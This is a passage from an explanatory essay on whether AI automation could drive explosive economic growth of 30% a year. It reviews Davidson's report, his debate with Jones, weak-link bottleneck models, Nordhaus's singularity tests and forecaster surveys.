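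The task model is a poor test of this idea. Davidson, crediting Trammell and Korinek, notes that adding a new task to the model can only reduce output, because everything else then depends on that task too. Jones and Tonetti explored a version with new kinds of goods and found that it gave many of the same predictions, but left it for future research because it was much more complicated.

### Weak links

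Economists often call such bottlenecks "weak links". Benjamin Jones applied the idea to research in his 2025 paper. With σ at 1/2 and machines taking a third of the research budget, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. This is more than 1.5 because a laboratory can use the money it saves on machines to hire more people. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, and microscopes, buildings and so on stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

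The gain is much larger when AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. If it did 90% of their current tasks with infinite productivity, research could run up to 225 times as fast, compared with 4 times if it did 25%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to do about half of the tasks, however capable it is. Jones accepts that research could speed up enormously without full automation. He adds that the economy has a "double bottleneck", because fast progress in some fields still has to combine with slow progress in others.

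Much depends on σ between tasks for the economy as a whole, but the evidence on it is indirect, and none of it comes from an economy in which AI does most of the work. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3. They cite a survey of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. All of these measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit for σ between tasks. Benjamin Jones bases his value of 1/2 on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared combinations of people, not of people and machines. Davidson's value of 2/3 is near the top of the range.

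Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even with the existing machines improving as fast as they did. The result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks had been automated and when. Based on those estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

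Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If the historical pattern for American business continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computer-industry machines did between 1987 and 2017, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that faster case, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. So even with σ at 0.3, full automation leads to explosive growth well before Davidson's deadline of 2100.

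Long-run growth would be limited if people still had to do even a small share of tasks. If they had to keep doing 5% of tasks forever, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6, or roughly five years' worth of 30% growth. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, which delays the large gains.

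Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Charles Jones's work, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses, mainly because its author expects earlier automation. AI's recent progress in software makes early automation more believable, but software is only about 2% of American GDP. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, doing all software work with infinite productivity would directly raise output by about 2% if σ is 1/2. Robots that could fix a leaking toilet or look after toddlers would be much stronger evidence that the last weak links are disappearing.

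## Could an economy really grow by 30% a year, and for how long?

Even without bottlenecks, growth of 30% a year would be far faster than any large economy has achieved. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, helped by technology that richer countries had already developed. Benjamin Jones thought 30% was "way outside any historical precedent" and expected severe practical obstacles even if the technology worked.

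### Is a tenfold rise a precedent?

Davidson replied that growth has exceeded its historical range before. Annual growth in gross world product rose about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then tenfold again to 3%. People in 1750 had never seen growth above 0.3%, but they would have been wrong to treat that as a limit.

Jones objected to measuring the historical rise in growth as a ratio, because the result depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03% a year, the rate has risen a hundredfold. If it was zero, the rise is infinite, and even 300% growth would seem to have a precedent. Measured in percentage points, the rise is about 3 either way. Jones concluded that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, whereas Davidson's scenario needs a rise of 27.

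Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. The first points out that growth has already risen tenfold. The second answers that history shows a gain of only about 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The second would have been wrong. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP, so that the starting rate could not be arbitrarily low. At 0.03% a year, one doubling takes about 2,300 years. At 0.003%, it takes about 23,000 years, which is longer than the whole record.

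The example from 1600 shows that Jones's way of measuring can mislead, but it doesn't make Davidson's reliable. Someone in 5000 BCE who expected another tenfold rise would have been right, but would have had to wait more than 6,000 years. The record contains only two such rises, the data for the older one are very uncertain, and a third by 2100 would have to happen faster than either. These past rises are a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, which is all Davidson claimed for them. Any estimate of how likely 30% growth is has to come from the argument that AI can replace workers.

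Anton Korinek also warned about extrapolation in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of an earlier draft. He compared economic growth with the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years, then grew faster and faster until the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would predict animals tall enough to reach the moon by now. He thought several unrelated processes might have produced the historical acceleration in economic growth, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that neither steady nor accelerating growth would continue.

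### New equipment, old interests and slow experiments

Jones calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people 1,000 times richer. The correct figure is about 700; he reached 1,000 by rounding the doubling time down to 2.5 years. American incomes are now about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation, so on his figures those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson replied that most early progress went into feeding more people, so income understates that progress. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would fit in about a century of 3% growth. Jones agreed that he might have overstated the comparison.

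A century of change in ten years would still require a lot of building. Jones pointed out that air travel depends on airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and that something far faster would need its own versions of these. Building the new equipment is probably harder than scrapping the old. If the capital stock grows by 30% a year, anything more than five years old makes up at most 27% of it, even if nobody scraps anything, so at least 73% has to be built within five years.

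Davidson suggested starting with services that need little new infrastructure, such as those of AI doctors, lawyers and teachers. AI could also guide plumbers or factory workers through a job. Where the law required a human professional, that person could approve the AI's work.

Jones expected doctors and lawyers to try to block their replacements, as would the owners of equipment about to lose its value. He also thought governments were unlikely to dismiss large numbers of unionised staff. If a human had to check each piece of work, that check would become a new bottleneck. He noted that most people already live in countries that fail to use existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed.

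Davidson thought that politics could significantly delay explosive growth but not permanently prevent it. As with the preference for human carers, one region willing to automate would be enough, because others would copy it or it would come to dominate GWP. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 40% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about 18 years, but by then the country's economy would have grown more than 400-fold. It would need huge amounts of energy and materials, which other countries could refuse to sell. A country that started with 10% of world output would need only about ten years and a 33-fold expansion. The argument is therefore much stronger for the United States or China than for a small state with relaxed laws.

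Experiments could also slow growth. Jones argued that science needs new facts as well as new theories, and that an AI system might need a particle accelerator bigger than the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to test its ideas. If the machine took ten years to build, it would not be ready until a decade of explosive growth had ended.

Davidson didn't answer this point in their exchange, but his report includes physical experiments among the possible bottlenecks. He argued against such limits by noting that some companies grow by 30% a year, that AI workers could think much faster than people, and that some bacteria can double in ten minutes. These examples show that complex systems can grow quickly when something else supplies what they need. A company can hire staff and buy materials from the wider economy, and bacteria can feed on their surroundings. The world economy has no larger economy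 to draw on, so the examples are weak evidence that it could grow that fast.

### Could poor countries provide the growth?

Some people already consume more than $1 million in goods and services a year, while gross world product per person was about $10,000 when Davidson wrote. Bringing everyone up to $1 million would multiply output by 100, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Davidson argued that this wouldn't take much new infrastructure, since the goods and services already exist.

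Jones thought this was a different argument from the report's. The models of AI and growth describe advances in the world's best technology, whereas poor countries have failed to adopt technology that already exists. Economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict for this failure, and Jones had seen no account of how AI would solve those problems.

Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skilled workers, whom AI could supply. As evidence, he said that highly skilled people who move to poor countries earn almost as much there as in rich ones. Migration in the other direction supports Jones. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that people who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans. Their skills don't change when they move,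 so much of the gap must come from the technology and institutions around them.

Catching up would not, in any case, be enough to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, which requires more than ten years at 30%. Raising average world income to the American level would be a sixfold gain, or less than seven years of growth at that rate. Reaching an average of $1 million per person would then require the world to become about 17 times richer again, and no country has reached that average. Catch-up growth could provide much of a decade of 30% growth, but the rest would have to come from the advances that Jones doubted.

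### A decade or a century?

Jones objected most strongly to growth that continued indefinitely. A hundred years at 30% would multiply income by about 250 billion, which he considered practically infinite growth. If Davidson meant a limited period, "like a decade", then "things seem more plausible". Davidson agreed that such growth is less plausible the longer it lasts. Davidson's probability estimate requires it to last only a little over ten years, so the two were closer than they seemed from their opening statements.

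Paul Gaggl tried to work out when people would run out of things to consume. As a rough ceiling, he used $4 billion, the amount Bill Gates's wealth had grown in a year. Economic growth of 30% a year would take everyone from an average income of about $23,000 to that level in 46 years, compared with at least 600 years at 2%. Even if the population rose to 100 billion, it would take only about 56 years at 30%.

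The ceiling is very rough, because it is based on an increase in wealth rather than on consumption. But the result doesn't depend much on it. With a ceiling of $100 million a year, the time to reach it falls from 46 years to 32. Ten years of explosive growth would raise the average income to only about $318,000, and plenty of people already spend that much. The possibility that people will run out of things to buy is therefore a reason to expect explosive growth to end within decades, but it hardly affects whether such growth could last for ten years.

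Gaggl then asked what further growth would be for, suggesting that people might prefer more variety, in which case innovation and happiness could keep rising while output per person levelled off. Davidson answered that better technology could improve consumption without using more resources. Both could be right, since a better product adds to GWP only if statisticians measure the improvement.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts a shorter burst for a different reason. It draws on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that technology tends to improve by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If technology starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2% at first but only 1% once it reaches 200. In the American data, the yearly amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. On this view, AI would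 raise the yearly amount again, so the growth rate would jump and then gradually fall. But people did the research throughout those 130 years, so the pattern may not hold if AIs do the research and their number can grow with the economy.

### Whose economy would grow?

Korinek asked a more basic question: "growth in what?" GDP counts what people consume and what they invest in order to consume later. A data centre counts as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses would count as a cost of producing something else.

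Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one sell oil to the AI systems on the other and receive remarkable services in return. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year. But the services are only a small part of what the humans consume, and energy becomes more expensive for them as the AI systems buy more of it. Human GDP therefore grows modestly and could even fall. He considered a takeoff in AI alongside a fairly stagnant human economy to be one of the central scenarios.

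The kind of transformation Davidson was asked to investigate could therefore go unrecorded in GWP. At first, though, the two economies would be hard to separate. As long as people own the data centres, building more of them adds to GDP, so a rapid expansion of AI would show up in the figures. The two would be easier to separate if AI systems came to own and build their own equipment. Korinek also warned that an energy shortage might limit their growth in the short term. Davidson later told Jones that he wanted to distinguish the two economies more clearly, and that an economy that included consumption by AI systems could plausibly grow at 30% for longer.

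### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth were coming soon, some parts of the economy should already be changing. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such changes in American data up to about 2014. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, a lower bar than Davidson's. One of his tests concerned what people buy and six concerned how the economy produces it:

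| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a rising share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ was close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | The share rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year from 2000 | Positive, but not until about 2100 |
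| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | The share rose slowly | Positive, but over a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

The two positive results are simple extensions of past trends. Nordhaus estimated that growth would pass 20% in 2100, give or take 20 years, once capital received about 80% of income. He also warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

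Davidson thought these tests made explosive growth less likely before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of 2050 to 2100. Nordhaus's simulation supports that distinction. He assumed that capital improves by 10% a year and that σ is 1.25, and growth still took about 70 years to become explosive, so an economy on that path could look ordinary for decades.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends the tests. Its team, which includes Philip Trammell, dropped Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because they expect it to fall eventually if machines drive growth. In July 2026 they found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six of their 12 indicators were neutral, including growth in output and in both measures of productivity. Four gave mild evidence, and two gave strong evidence, namely capital's share of income and the share of software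 and research in business assets.

Six of the 12 indicators gave mild or strong evidence, when about two or three should have done so by chance if nothing had changed. But many of the indicators overlap. The method also compares recent figures with the level of the trend in 2010, so a trend that has only continued can count as strong evidence. Capital's share was already rising before modern AI, so its continued rise doesn't show that AI is the cause.

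The latest GDP figures are good but not extraordinary. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so one quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

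Investment has grown much faster. On the first official estimate for the same quarter, spending on information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Econbrowser notes that much of the AI spending went on imports, which reduced its net contribution to GDP. The spending shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but it doesn't yet show that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

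None of these figures can show what happens when machines replace people in most jobs, because that hasn't happened yet. Davidson and Jones would both expect fairly normal growth until it does. A lasting rise in productivity growth across many industries would be more informative than a boom in building data centres.

### What economists expect

Forecasters have been much more cautious than Davidson. He cited a 2018 survey of experts whose average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. They all thought it at least 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. Their forecasts come close to ruling out even one explosive decade, since ten years at 30% and 70 years at 2% average about 5% a year.

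Davidson gave several reasons not to rely too heavily on this survey. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They saw growth data for the twentieth century but not for earlier periods, and nobody asked them about advanced AI or about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

Karger and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking directly about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of American growth overall, and also in a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The median forecasts for yearly growth in 2045–2049 were:

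| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, not of how soon it would arrive, so faster AI progress alone would not settle the disagreement.

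Few economists replied to the survey, and none had experienced such an economy. But their forecasts are far below Davidson's, whose figures imply a 60% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if virtual workers arrive in time. Karger and colleagues also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance at about 50% under a similar condition. Davidson's longer horizon explains only part of the difference, because by 2049 AI in the rapid scenario would have been able to do most human work for almost 20 years, and Davidson expected growth to reach 30% within years, not decades.
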